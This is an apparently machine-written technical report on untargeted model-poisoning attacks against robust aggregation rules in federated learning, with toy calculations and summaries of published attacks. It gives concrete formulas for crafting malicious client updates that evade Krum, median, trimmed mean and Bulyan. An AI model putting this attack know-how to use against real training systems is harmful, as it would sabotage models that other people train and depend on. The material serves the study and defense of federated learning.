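# Optimization-based untargeted model poisoning attacks on robust aggregation in federated learning

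## Federated learning, robust aggregation rules and what the attacker controls

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, such as phones or hospitals. Each participant, or client, uses its own data to compute a change to the shared model and sends only that change to a central server, which combines the changes from all clients. An attacker who controls a client can send any change at all. If the aim is to make the shared model worse on all inputs, the attack is called untargeted model poisoning. Robust aggregation rules defend against such attacks by combining the changes in ways that limit the influence of a minority of arbitrary ones. In an optimization-based attack on these rules, the attacker computes, in every round of training, the most damaging change that the server's rule will still admit.

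Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) made the first systematic study of such attacks in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*. In *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), Shejwalkar and Houmansadr put them into a general framework and used it to build considerably more damaging attacks. The term "Byzantine" comes from distributed computing, where it describes a failure in which a machine may send any message, including one chosen to do harm.

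### One training round

There are $n$ clients, and the model consists of $d$ adjustable numbers, called parameters. A round has three steps.

1. The server sends the current model to the clients.
2. Each client trains that model a little further on its own data, usually by stochastic gradient descent. It draws a small random batch of examples, computes the direction in which the model's error on the batch rises fastest, and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. Then it sends the result back.
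3. The server turns everything it has received into a single change by means of a fixed function, the aggregation rule, and applies that change to the model. The next round starts from there.

In this report, an update is the change to the model (or the gradient) that one client sends in one round. Clients in Fang and colleagues' setup send whole retrained models, but they note that this makes no difference for the rules they study. Some systems have a few dozen or a few hundred clients, all of which take part in every round. Others have millions of devices, and the server samples some of them each round.

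The server never sees the data, so it has no way of checking that an update came out of real training. With the usual aggregation rule, a plain average, that is fatal. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single malicious client can make the server arrive at any vector whatever, and the proof is one line of arithmetic. Suppose the other clients send $u_1, \dots, u_{n-1}$ and the attacker wants the average to be $v$. It sends

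$$n v - (u_1 + \dots + u_{n-1}),$$

and the honest contributions cancel. The same trick works for any weighted sum in which the malicious client's weight is not zero.

In a small example, which we call the toy round, five honest clients train a model with two parameters and send the updates (1.0, 0.4), (1.2, 0.6), (0.8, 0.5), (1.1, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.8). Their mean, the honest mean $\mu$, is (1.0, 0.5). One malicious client joins them and aims to reverse the training step exactly, so that the average becomes (−1.0, −0.5). For that, the six updates must sum to (−6.0, −3.0). The honest updates sum to (5.0, 2.5), so the malicious client sends (−11.0, −5.5). An attacker who cannot see the other updates will not hit the target exactly, but can still wreck the model by sending an enormous update.

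The full toy round has two malicious clients, so $n = 7$ and, writing $m$ for the number of malicious clients, $m = 2$.

### Five robust aggregation rules

Blanchard and colleagues showed that if the server picks the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, instead of averaging, it can tolerate one malicious client but not two. In the toy round, suppose the first malicious client sends (−100, −100) and the second sends the average of the other six updates, about (−15.83, −16.25). The average of a set of points has the smallest sum of squared distances to them, so the server picks the second malicious client's update.

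Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues propose instead, leaves distant updates out of the sum. For each update $u_i$ the server finds the $n - m - 2$ other updates nearest to it in Euclidean distance and computes the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \text{ among the } n-m-2 \text{ nearest to } i} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2 .$$

Krum then takes the single update with the lowest score as the result. The number of malicious clients that the server has planned for is $m$. At most $m - 1$ of a malicious update's neighbors can also be malicious, so at least $n - 2m - 1$ of the neighbors in its score must be honest. It can therefore get the lowest score only if it is close to some honest updates. In the example above with two colluding clients, the second client's update scores about 1,675, while the lowest honest score is 0.18.

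Blanchard and colleagues also discuss searching for the tightest group of $n - m$ updates, but with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, this means comparing about $5 \times 10^{20}$ groups. Krum requires little more than computing the distance between each pair of updates.

Krum keeps only one update, which wastes most of the round's training, so Multi-Krum averages $k$ updates chosen by their Krum scores. It has two versions. In the original, the server runs Krum, sets the winner aside, and runs Krum again on the remaining updates, repeating until it has $k$ updates, subject to $n - k > 2m + 2$. In the simpler version, which Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) analyze in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, the server computes all scores once and averages the $k$ updates with the lowest scores, where $k$ can be as large as $n - m$. Both versions are the same as Krum when $k = 1$. Bareilles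 and colleagues list many papers that prefer Multi-Krum to Krum in practice, and they bound Multi-Krum's worst-case error. The number of neighbors used in the score matters a little. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) uses $n - m - 1$ neighbors, which raises the number of malicious clients the method can handle from just under $(n-2)/2$ to just under $n/2$.

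Krum and Multi-Krum treat an update as one point in space. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) presents two rules that handle each parameter separately.

- Coordinate-wise trimmed mean: for each parameter, the server sorts the $n$ values it has received, drops the $\beta$ largest and the $\beta$ smallest, and averages the $n - 2\beta$ that remain. The number $\beta$ must be at least $m$, so that the trimming can remove every malicious value even if all of them sit at the same end. Experimenters commonly set $\beta = m$.
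- Coordinate-wise median: for each parameter, the server takes the middle value, or the mean of the two middle values when $n$ is even. It needs no estimate of $m$.

Either rule can return a vector that no client sent, because different parameters may come from different clients.

Bulyan, the rule introduced in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018), combines the two approaches. The distance between two updates adds up their differences over all $d$ parameters, so in a large model two honest updates lie far apart even if they differ only slightly in each parameter. A malicious update can therefore match the honest ones in every parameter but one, put a very large value there, and still be no farther away than an honest update. Bulyan addresses this in two stages. First, the server applies Krum repeatedly until it has selected $\theta = n - 2m$ updates. Then,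 for each parameter, it finds the median of the $\theta$ selected values and averages the $\theta - 2m$ values closest to that median. With 100 clients and $m = 20$, the first stage keeps 60 updates and the second averages 20 values per parameter. Bulyan is slow because it runs Krum many times in each round, and Fang and colleagues leave it out of their main experiments for that reason.

The rules differ in how many malicious clients their designers allow for.

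| Rule | Condition | Largest $m$ when $n = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | $2m + 2 < n$ | 48 |
| Multi-Krum, repeated selection | $2m + 2 < n - k$ | 43 for $k = 10$ |
| Multi-Krum, one pass with $n-m-1$ neighbors | $2m < n$, $k \le n - m$ | 49 |
| Trimmed mean | $m \le \beta < n/2$ | 49 |
| Median | $m < n/2$, with some slack | 49 at most |
| Bulyan | $n \ge 4m + 3$ | 24 |

All of these rules are memoryless, meaning the server uses only the current round's updates and keeps no record of how a client behaved before. The formal guarantees the conditions provide are a separate question from how many malicious clients they permit.

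### The toy round under a crude attack

If both malicious clients in the toy round send (−100, −100), the plain average of the seven updates is about (−27.9, −28.2), which ruins the model.

Under Krum, each score is the sum of the squared distances to the $7 - 2 - 2 = 3$ nearest neighbors. For the honest update (1.0, 0.4), these are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.08, so its score is 0.18. The other honest updates score between 0.32 and 0.40. The two malicious updates are identical, so the distance between them is zero, but each one's other two nearest neighbors are distant honest updates, which bring its score to roughly 40,500. The server therefore returns (1.0, 0.4), very near the honest mean of (1.0, 0.5). One-pass Multi-Krum with $k = 5$ returns exactly the honest mean, because it averages the five updates with the lowest scores, which are the five honest ones.

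The trimmed mean with $\beta = 2$ drops the two smallest and two largest values of each parameter. The seven values of the first parameter, in order, are −100, −100, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, so 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 remain, with mean 0.9. For the second parameter, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 remain, with mean 0.37. The trimmed mean is (0.9, 0.37), and the median, which takes the fourth value in each list, is (0.9, 0.4). Bulyan would need eleven clients to allow for two malicious ones, so it does not apply here.

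The rules work, although the trimmed mean and the median come out slightly low. When the server removed two malicious values from the bottom of each list, it also removed the two highest honest values from the top. The size of the malicious values did not cause this. The trimmed mean and the median would have been exactly the same if both malicious clients had sent (0.7, 0.1), an update that nobody would find suspicious.

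Yin and colleagues saw similar protection in a real training run. They split MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, among 40 machines and corrupted two of them by replacing each label $y$ with $9 - y$, so that a 0 became a 9. A simple classifier's accuracy fell from 88.0 percent without corruption to 76.8 percent with plain averaging, but only to 87.2 percent with the median and 86.9 percent with the trimmed mean. This was a harder test than the (−100, −100) of the toy round because the corrupted machines sent values of moderate size. However, unlike in an optimized attack, their updates were not tailored to the aggregation rule.

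### Poisoning updates and poisoning data

Attacks on training differ in their goals. A targeted attack makes the model fail on particular inputs while it works normally on others. One well-known type plants a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave whenever an input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. Fang and colleagues describe it as a form of denial of service, which a company might use against a competitor's system. The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) also lists attacks that extract private information from the model or reconstruct training examples without affecting accuracy.

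The usual measure of an untargeted attack is its impact, which is the model's accuracy without the attack minus its accuracy under attack, in percentage points, with the same aggregation rule in both runs. If the attack lowers accuracy from 90 to 60 percent, the impact is 30 points. On a task with ten equally common classes, random guessing gets 10 percent right, so an impact of 80 points would make that model no better than guessing. Fang and colleagues normally evaluate the model from the last round, whereas Shejwalkar and Houmansadr use the best model from any round, as judged on validation data. The second method favors the defender because the server can keep a good early model even if later rounds make it worse.

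Attacks also differ in where the attacker intervenes. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training examples on its clients and lets them train as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker writes the update directly. A model-poisoning attacker can send any update that corrupted data could produce, so model poisoning is at least as strong for an attacker who can do either. Measuring how much stronger it is in practice requires experiments.

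Fang and colleagues compared model poisoning with back-gradient optimization, then the leading untargeted data-poisoning method for classifiers with more than two classes. Back-gradient optimization chooses poisoned examples by solving two nested problems. The inner problem trains a model on the poisoned data, and the outer one adjusts the poisoned examples so that even the best model the inner problem can find has a high loss. Alternating between the two is slow, so the researchers had to cut MNIST down to 6,000 examples, which they spread over 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. They let the data-poisoning attacker see every client's data. Generating 240 poisoned examples took ten days on one graphics card.

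Those examples were not duds. In ordinary centralized training, with all the data in one place, they raised the error rate from 10 to 16 percent. In the federated setting the researchers tried putting them all on one malicious client and spreading them evenly over the malicious clients, and compared both with their own model poisoning. In terms of attack impact, the results were:

| Aggregation rule | Poisoned data on one client | Poisoned data spread out | Model poisoning, partial knowledge | Model poisoning, full knowledge |
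|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1 | 5 | 44 | 59 |
| Krum | 1 | 2 | 62 | 66 |
| Trimmed mean | 0 | 1 | 15 | 20 |
| Median | 0 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

Full knowledge here means that the attacker sees all honest updates, while partial knowledge means that it sees only the updates its own clients would have sent if they were honest. Data poisoning had almost no effect against robust rules. Model poisoning did more damage under every rule, even with partial knowledge, although the data poisoner had seen all the data.

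The comparison is a little unfair to data poisoning because the method's slowness limited the poison to 240 examples, while the 20 malicious clients held about 1,200. Label flipping is faster and helps fill this gap, since it corrupts every example on the malicious clients, using the same relabeling as Yin and colleagues. On the full MNIST data with the simple classifier, it had an impact of at most 2 points under Krum, trimmed mean or median. On CH-MNIST, a set of 5,000 colorectal cancer tissue images, its impact was 14 points under Krum and 20 under the trimmed mean. Data poisoning can therefore hurt a robust rule's performance on some tasks, though Fang and colleagues' partial-knowledge model poisoning had a larger impact in the same two settings, at 44 and 52 points.

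### The attacker's powers and knowledge

Model-poisoning papers largely assume the same attacker. It controls $m$ of the $n$ clients, with $m < n/2$, either by taking over real clients or by registering fake ones. Like any client, it receives the global model at the start of every round. Its clients can coordinate, and each can send any vector to the server. It does not control the server and cannot alter what honest clients send. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (Shome and Eiers, 2026) still makes these assumptions, with 9 malicious clients out of 25.

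The limit is one half because the server cannot see the clients' data and can only check which updates agree with most of the others. If most clients were malicious, their updates would set that standard. When the server samples clients, a limit on the malicious share of the whole population may not hold in every round, since a small sample can by chance contain a higher proportion of malicious clients.

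Krum and trimmed mean both need a value for $m$, which a real server would have to guess. Experiments often help the defender by giving the server the true value. Fang and colleagues do this deliberately, because an attack that succeeds against a server given the true value should do at least as well against one that has to guess.

The attacker's knowledge varies more than its capabilities. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr classify attackers by whether they see the honest clients' updates and whether they know the aggregation rule.

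| | Knows the aggregation rule | Does not know it |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge: sees all honest updates | Tailored attack with exact inputs; the strongest attacker | Agnostic attack with exact inputs |
| Partial knowledge: sees only its own clients' honest updates | Tailored attack based on estimates | Agnostic attack based on estimates; the weakest attacker |

An attacker computes a tailored attack for a particular aggregation rule, and an agnostic attack without knowing which rule the server uses. The attacker could plausibly know the rule, because, as Fang and colleagues note, a service provider might publish it so that participants trust the system. Seeing every honest update is much harder, because clients send their updates only to the server. Both papers assume full knowledge mainly to estimate the worst case.

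An attacker with partial knowledge has to rely on its own clients' data. It trains honestly on each client and, instead of submitting the resulting updates, uses their mean and spread to estimate those of the honest updates. The quality of the estimates depends on how many clients the attacker has and how similar the clients' data are. If all data are drawn independently from one distribution (independent and identically distributed, or IID), twenty malicious clients give reasonable estimates for the other eighty. If the data differ between clients, as they do between phones with different owners, they are non-IID and the estimates may be biased. In the toy round, a partial-knowledge attacker would have only two updates from which to estimate.

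In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's framework, the malicious update has the form $\mu + \gamma p$, where $\mu$ is the honest mean or the attacker's estimate of it, $p$ is a perturbation direction, and $\gamma$ sets how far the update moves from $\mu$ along $p$. Searching over all directions is not feasible in a model with millions of parameters, so the attacker fixes $p$ in advance, for instance as the reverse of the honest mean, and searches only for the best $\gamma$. The crude attack in the toy round used a $\gamma$ so large that Krum could not select the result. The attacker needs to find the largest $\gamma$ at which Krum still selects the malicious update.

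## What the robustness guarantees leave open

The proofs for Krum, the trimmed mean and the median bound either the distance between the server's result and the honest one, or the error of the finished model up to an unstated constant. An attacker can do a lot of damage without violating either kind of bound.

### What the original papers proved

Blanchard and colleagues assume IID data, so that each honest update is the true gradient $g$ plus random noise. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each parameter, an honest update typically lies at a distance of $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ from $g$. Their theorem on Krum requires $2m + 2 < n$ and

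$$\eta \sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g \rVert, \qquad \eta = \sqrt{2\left(n - m + \frac{m(n-m-2) + m^2(n-m-1)}{n-2m-2}\right)} .$$

Krum's expected output then lies within $\eta\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ of $g$. Since this radius is smaller than $\|g\|$, the angle between the expected output and $g$ is less than 90 degrees.

The main case in the proof is the one where Krum picks a malicious update. That update's score is no higher than the score of any honest update. An honest update's score leaves out $m + 1$ of the other updates. Only $m$ updates are malicious, so at least one of those left out is honest, and it is at least as far away as any malicious update the score includes. Distances between honest updates therefore bound the honest scores, which in turn limits how far the chosen update can be from the honest ones.

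With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, $\eta$ is about 36, so the noise must be less than one thirty-sixth of the gradient's length. Larger batches reduce the noise only with the square root of the batch size, so if the noise started out as long as the gradient, clients would need batches about 1,300 times larger. The gradient also shrinks as training nears a minimum, while the noise does not. Blanchard and colleagues therefore conclude only that the model reaches an "almost flat" region, where the gradient's length is at most $\eta\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$.

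Later work found much smaller constants. Bareilles and colleagues define a rule's robustness coefficient as the largest possible ratio of the squared distance between the rule's result and the honest mean to the average squared distance of the honest updates from that mean. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) had shown that the coefficient is at most $6(n-m)/(n-2m)$ for Krum with one more neighbor in the score, and Bareilles and colleagues reduce the 6 to about 5.83. The table gives their bounds for 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The last column gives the square root of each bound, which limits how far the rule's result can be from the honest mean, as a multiple of the honest updates' typical distance from that mean.

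| Rule | Robustness coefficient | Worst-case distance from the honest mean |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1.6 to 7.8 | 1.3 to 2.8 |
| Multi-Krum, $k = 80$ | 1.3 to 4.4 | 1.2 to 2.1 |
| Any rule | at least 0.33 | at least 0.58 |

The last row follows from a short argument. Suppose 80 clients send 0 and 20 send 1. If the 20 are malicious, all honest clients sent 0, and a robust rule has to return 0. But the 20 malicious clients could instead be among those that sent 0. The honest mean is then 0.25, but the server still returns 0 because it receives the same 100 numbers.

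Yin and colleagues bound the error of the finished model instead. Each client holds $N$ examples from a common distribution, and the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward in every direction and has a single minimum. With $\alpha = m/n$, the final parameters lie within

$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}} + \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

of the best ones if the server uses the median. For the trimmed mean, the $1/N$ term disappears. Yin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on $\alpha/\sqrt{N} + 1/\sqrt{nN}$, which makes the trimmed mean "order-optimal".

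The guarantee for the trimmed mean assumes that gradients are very rarely extreme. The guarantee for the median assumes only that their variance and skewness are bounded, but skewness causes an error even without an attacker. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) describes a distribution with mean 1.5 and median about 1.26, and adding honest clients does not reduce that difference. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, Yin and colleagues prove only that the gradient becomes small in at least one round, which can also happen at a bad model.

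### Hidden constants

Fang and colleagues point out that the $\tilde{O}$ notation omits constants, so $1/\sqrt{N}$ and $100/\sqrt{N}$ count as the same bound. The theorems hold for any malicious updates, including optimized ones, but the model can still become useless. In one experiment, an attack on Krum raised a neural network's error rate on MNIST from 0.11 to 0.75, an impact of 64 percentage points. A neural network's loss is not convex, so this is not a clean test of the order-optimal bounds. The 20-point impact on the trimmed mean in the earlier comparison with data poisoning is more relevant to those bounds.

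The constants in Yin and colleagues' full theorems can be large. One factor in the median's bound is about 4 when the malicious share is well below one half, but reaches about 37 as the theorem's safety margin narrows to 0.01. Another factor is the total gradient noise, which grows like $\sqrt{d}$ in their linear regression example. The trimmed mean's bound contains a factor of $d$.

The median's theorem also has a condition that rules out most practical systems:

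$$\alpha + \sqrt{\frac{d \log(1 + nN\hat{L}D)}{n(1-\alpha)}} + 0.47\,\frac{S}{\sqrt{N}} < \frac{1}{2} .$$

Here $S$ bounds the skewness, $\hat{L}$ measures how quickly the gradient can change, and $D$ is the diameter of the allowed parameter space. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, the square root has to stay below 0.3. If the logarithm is at least 1, the model can therefore have at most seven parameters, while a linear classifier for MNIST has 7,850. The median may still work well on such a model, as it did in Yin and colleagues' experiment, but their theorem does not guarantee it.

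### Room for one very large value

Krum's weakness to one very large value, the reason for Bulyan, can be put in numbers. Suppose that the noise is independent across parameters, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about $2d\sigma^2$, but from an honest update to the honest mean $\mu$ it is only about $d\sigma^2$. A malicious client that sends $\mu$ is therefore closer to the honest clients than they are to one another. It can use up the difference by adding some amount $\delta$ to a single parameter, which raises its squared distance to $d\sigma^2 + \delta^2$. This reaches the honest level of $2d\sigma^2$ only when

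$$\delta = \sigma\sqrt{d} .$$

In a model with a million parameters, that is a shift of 1,000 standard deviations, while honest values are rarely more than four standard deviations from their mean.

Colluding clients can submit updates even farther from the honest mean. If 20 malicious clients out of 100 all send the same vector, each has 19 neighbors at distance zero and 59 honest neighbors. Each malicious update therefore scores $59(d\sigma^2 + \delta^2)$, compared with about $78 \times 2d\sigma^2$ for an honest update. Krum picks the malicious vector as long as $\delta$ is below about $1.28\,\sigma\sqrt{d}$.

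*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* introduced an attack that a proof of convergence does not rule out, because a non-convex loss has many flat regions and some of them contain very poor models. An attacker can make training settle in one of these regions by pushing one parameter far enough. The paper demonstrated the attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Bulyan's second stage blocks a shift of length $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ in a single parameter, because enough honest clients survive the first stage to keep the averaged values within the range of the honest clients' values. The trimmed mean and the median also limit the shift in any one parameter. But none of these rules prevents a shift of about $\sigma$ in every parameter at once, which has the same length. The attack *A Little Is Enough*, described in the next section, exploits this.

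### Inner product manipulation

A small training step lowers the loss only if the server's result has a positive inner product with the true gradient, meaning that the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. (The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries.) Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, attack this condition directly. Every malicious client sends

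$$-\epsilon \mu ,$$

the honest mean reversed and multiplied by a positive number $\epsilon$. A plain average of all updates is then $\frac{n - m - m\epsilon}{n}\,\mu$, which reverses once $\epsilon$ exceeds $(n-m)/m$. In the toy round this threshold is $5/2 = 2.5$. The median does not reverse for any positive $\epsilon$. Both malicious values lie below all the honest ones in each parameter, as in the crude attack, so the result is again (0.9, 0.4).

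The median can fail when honest updates disagree more. Xie and colleagues give the example of three honest values −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with mean 0.1, and two malicious values −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, which has the wrong sign. Their theorem covers the case $n = 2m + 1$, where the malicious clients are as many as they can be without a majority. If all malicious values lie below the honest ones, the median is the smallest honest value. An attacker can therefore reverse the expected result whenever every component of the true gradient is smaller in absolute value than

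$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n-m-1}} .$$

For 25 clients, 12 of them malicious, the limit is $0.29\,\sigma$. This estimate is cautious because, if the noise is normally distributed, the smallest of 13 honest values lies on average $1.67\,\sigma$ below the mean, so much larger gradients are vulnerable too.

Krum needs the opposite choice of $\epsilon$. A large one puts the malicious updates too far away, but with a small one they lie just on the wrong side of zero, close to one another and not very far from the honest updates. The theorem for Krum assumes $n = 2m + 3$, again the largest malicious share the rule permits. It also assumes that every honest update lies within $\lVert\mu\rVert$ of the mean and that no two honest updates are closer together than $\epsilon\lVert\mu\rVert$. All but two of a malicious update's neighbors are then identical copies of it, so its score is at most $2(\epsilon+2)^2\lVert\mu\rVert^2$.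 An honest score is at least $(n-m-2)\,\epsilon^2\lVert\mu\rVert^2$. Krum picks the malicious vector if

$$n - m > \frac{2(\epsilon+2)^2}{\epsilon^2} + 2 ,$$

which means more than 20 honest clients for $\epsilon = 1$ and more than 884 for $\epsilon = 0.1$.

In practice, far fewer are enough. Xie and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, started the attack after the network had made some progress, and averaged each result over ten runs. They used 12 malicious clients against the median and 11 against Krum, leaving 14 honest clients in the Krum test.

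| Rule | Attack succeeds | Attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| Median, 12 of 25 malicious | $\epsilon$ = 0.1 and 10; training stalls at $\epsilon = 0$ | $\epsilon$ = −10 |
| Krum, 11 of 25 malicious | small positive $\epsilon$, and still at $\epsilon = 1$ | $\epsilon$ = 10 |

The results also explain why both rules looked safe. Blanchard and colleagues tested Krum against the reversed gradient, but they scaled it to a great length, which corresponds to a large $\epsilon$. Yin and colleagues' flipped labels probably produced values on both sides of the honest ones, where they partly cancel each other. The main reservation about the new experiments is that the malicious share, 44 to 48 percent, is close to the maximum the rules allow.

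Xie and colleagues argue that earlier guarantees concerned distance when they should have concerned direction. This criticism is slightly unfair to Blanchard and colleagues, whose definition of resilience requires a positive inner product. But Blanchard and colleagues can prove that Krum meets this requirement only while the noise is small compared with the gradient, and Xie and colleagues note that this condition fails as training converges.

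### The spread of honest updates relative to their mean

Whether an attacker can reverse the result depends heavily on how much honest clients disagree compared with how far they jointly want to move the model. The ratio of spread to mean length expresses this:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\lVert \mu \rVert}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} \lVert u_i - \mu \rVert^2} \;\approx\; \frac{\sqrt{d}\,\sigma}{\lVert \mu \rVert} .$$

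In the toy round, the honest updates have a spread of 0.245 and their mean has length 1.118, so $\rho$ is 0.22. Suppose the mean stays at (1.0, 0.5) but every honest update is five or ten times as far from it as before. The attacker uses $\epsilon = 0.1$ against Krum and $\epsilon = 10$ against the median.

| Honest spread | $\rho$ | Krum returns | Median returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 | (1.0, 0.4) | (0.9, 0.4) |
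| Five times wider | 1.10 | (−0.1, −0.05) | (0.5, 0.0) |
| Ten times wider | 2.19 | (−0.1, −0.05) | (0.0, −0.5) |

Krum has already reversed at five times the spread, while the median still makes some progress there and reverses only at ten times. The plain average would be the same in all three rows because it depends on $\epsilon$ but not on the spread.

A bound on distance can exclude reversal only if it is shorter than $\mu$. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, Bareilles and colleagues' upper bounds therefore exclude reversal for Krum up to a ratio of 0.36 and for Multi-Krum with $k = 80$ up to 0.48. Because of the 0.58 in the last row of their table, no bound of this kind can exclude reversal for any aggregation rule above a ratio of 1.73.

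The ratio tends to rise during training because $\mu$ shrinks while the noise from small batches remains. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that memoryless rules cannot fully remove the resulting error. In *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault call the need for a low ratio the main weakness of existing defenses. In their method, each client sends a running total of its gradients that gives older ones less weight. The part that successive gradients share builds up faster than the noise, so the ratio falls even though the spread grows. They tested this in 3,680 training runs with two attacks and six defenses. Where an attack had cut the best accuracy by at least 20 percent, the method always raised it again, and in more than 60 percent of those cases it recovered at least 20 percent.

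## Small perturbations hidden in the variance of honest updates

Disagreement among honest clients gives an attacker a second opening, one that does not require reversing the honest mean. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, shift every parameter by a small multiple of its standard deviation. Each malicious client sends

$$\mu - z\sigma ,$$

where $\sigma$ stands for the vector of all $d$ standard deviations and $z$ is usually below 2. In the form $\mu + \gamma p$, the perturbation direction is $p = -\sigma$ and the scaling factor is $\gamma = z$. In most parameters a few honest clients send values at least this far from the mean, so no single malicious value looks odd. The small shifts still add up: at $z = 1$ they are together as long as the single very large value that Krum can miss.

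The attacker does not need to know the server's aggregation rule and needs data from only some of the participants. Baruch and colleagues present this as the first attack on distributed learning that does not require access to everyone's data.

### Choosing the size of the shift

The derivation starts from the median. If all malicious clients send the same value for a parameter, that value becomes the median when enough honest values lie farther from the mean in the same direction. The attacker proceeds in four steps.

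1. Its $m$ clients train honestly. For each parameter $j$, the attacker takes the mean and standard deviation of their $m$ results as estimates of $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$.
2. It counts how many honest clients it lacks for a majority: $s = \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor - m$. These are the clients it has to "seduce", as Baruch and colleagues put it.
3. It looks up the largest $z$ that should leave $s$ honest values beyond the malicious one. With $\Phi(z)$ for the probability that a normally distributed value lies less than $z$ standard deviations above its mean, the condition is

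$$\Phi(z) < \frac{n-s}{n} .$$

4. All malicious clients send $\mu_j - z\sigma_j$ for every parameter.

The first version of the paper adds $z\sigma$, while most later descriptions subtract it. The derivation is the same either way because the normal distribution is symmetric.

In the paper's example, 24 of 50 clients are malicious. A majority is 26, so $s = 2$. The fraction is $48/50 = 0.96$, and a table of the normal distribution gives $z = 1.75$.

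There is a slip in this calculation. Only honest clients can supply the two values beyond the malicious one, and there are 26 of them, not 50. If 4 percent of honest values lie beyond $1.75\,\sigma$, the attacker can expect one such value instead of two. The version submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, divides by the number of honest clients:

$$\Phi(z) < \frac{n-m-s}{n-m} .$$

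A published NeurIPS (2019) review restates the condition in this form, which *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (2022) attributes to Baruch and colleagues. The example then gives $24/26 \approx 0.923$ and $z \approx 1.43$.

Even with the corrected value, the malicious value is the median in only some parameters. If the honest values are normally distributed and the attacker knows their mean and spread exactly, at least two of the 26 lie beyond $1.43\,\sigma$ in about 60 percent of parameters, and beyond $1.75\,\sigma$ in about 28 percent. But the attack loses little when only one honest value lies beyond the malicious one, because the median of the 50 values is then halfway between the malicious value and the next honest one.

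The permitted shift depends strongly on the number of malicious clients. For 51 clients, the number in the paper's experiments, the two formulas give:

| Malicious clients | Honest values needed beyond | $z$, first version | $z$, NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 12 | 14 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 6 | 1.19 | 0.86 |
| 24 | 2 | 1.76 | 1.45 |

### The toy round

In the toy round, $n = 7$ and $m = 2$, so the attacker needs $s = 4 - 2 = 2$ honest values to lie beyond its own. The honest standard deviations are 0.141 for the first parameter and 0.2 for the second. With full knowledge and the first formula, the attacker gets $\Phi(z) < 5/7$ and $z \approx 0.57$, and both malicious clients send about (0.92, 0.39).

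For the first parameter, the values in order are 0.8, 0.9, 0.92, 0.92, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. Two honest values lie below the malicious ones, so the median is the malicious value, 0.92. For the second parameter, only one honest value, 0.2, lies below the malicious value of 0.39, so the median is an honest value, 0.40. The NeurIPS formula gives $\Phi(z) < 3/5$ and $z \approx 0.25$. The malicious update is then about (0.96, 0.45), which is the median in both parameters.

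| Rule | Crude attack, (−100, −100) | $z = 0.57$ | $z = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (−27.9, −28.2) | (0.98, 0.47) | (0.99, 0.49) |
| Median | (0.90, 0.40) | (0.92, 0.40) | (0.96, 0.45) |
| Trimmed mean, $\beta = 2$ | (0.90, 0.37) | (0.95, 0.43) | (0.98, 0.47) |
| Krum | (1.00, 0.40) | (0.92, 0.39) | (0.96, 0.45) |

Against the median and the trimmed mean, the crude attack moves the result farther from the honest mean of (1.0, 0.5) than either small shift does. More generally, lowering a malicious value never raises the median or the trimmed mean, so an attacker who knows that the server uses one of these rules and wants to push a parameter down loses nothing by sending an enormous negative value. The small shift works better against the other rules; Krum, for example, rejects the crude update and selects the small one.

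The damage in the toy round is small because the honest updates are close together. If every honest update were ten times as far from the mean, the standard deviations would be ten times as large, and the attacker would send about (0.20, −0.63). Krum would still select that update, since all the distances would grow by the same factor.

### Why Krum and Bulyan accept the same update

If the noise is again independent across parameters, the squared distance between two honest updates is about $2d\sigma^2$. A malicious update has the shift but no noise, so its squared distance from an honest update is about $(1 + z^2)\,d\sigma^2$. When $z$ is below 1, the malicious update is closer to the honest updates than they are to one another.

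Baruch and colleagues attribute the weakness to the number of parameters. Krum is meant to select an update that is near the mean in every parameter, but when a model has a million of them, even the best honest update is far from the mean in some.

Identical copies widen the attacker's margin, as they did with a single large value. The malicious update beats a typical honest one as long as

$$1 + z^2 < \frac{2(n-m-2)}{n-2m-1} .$$

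For 51 clients, this allows $z$ up to about 1.26 with 10 malicious clients and 1.36 with 12. A single malicious client has no other clients sending copies of its update, so its $z$ must stay below 1. It can still do full damage, because Krum returns only one update.

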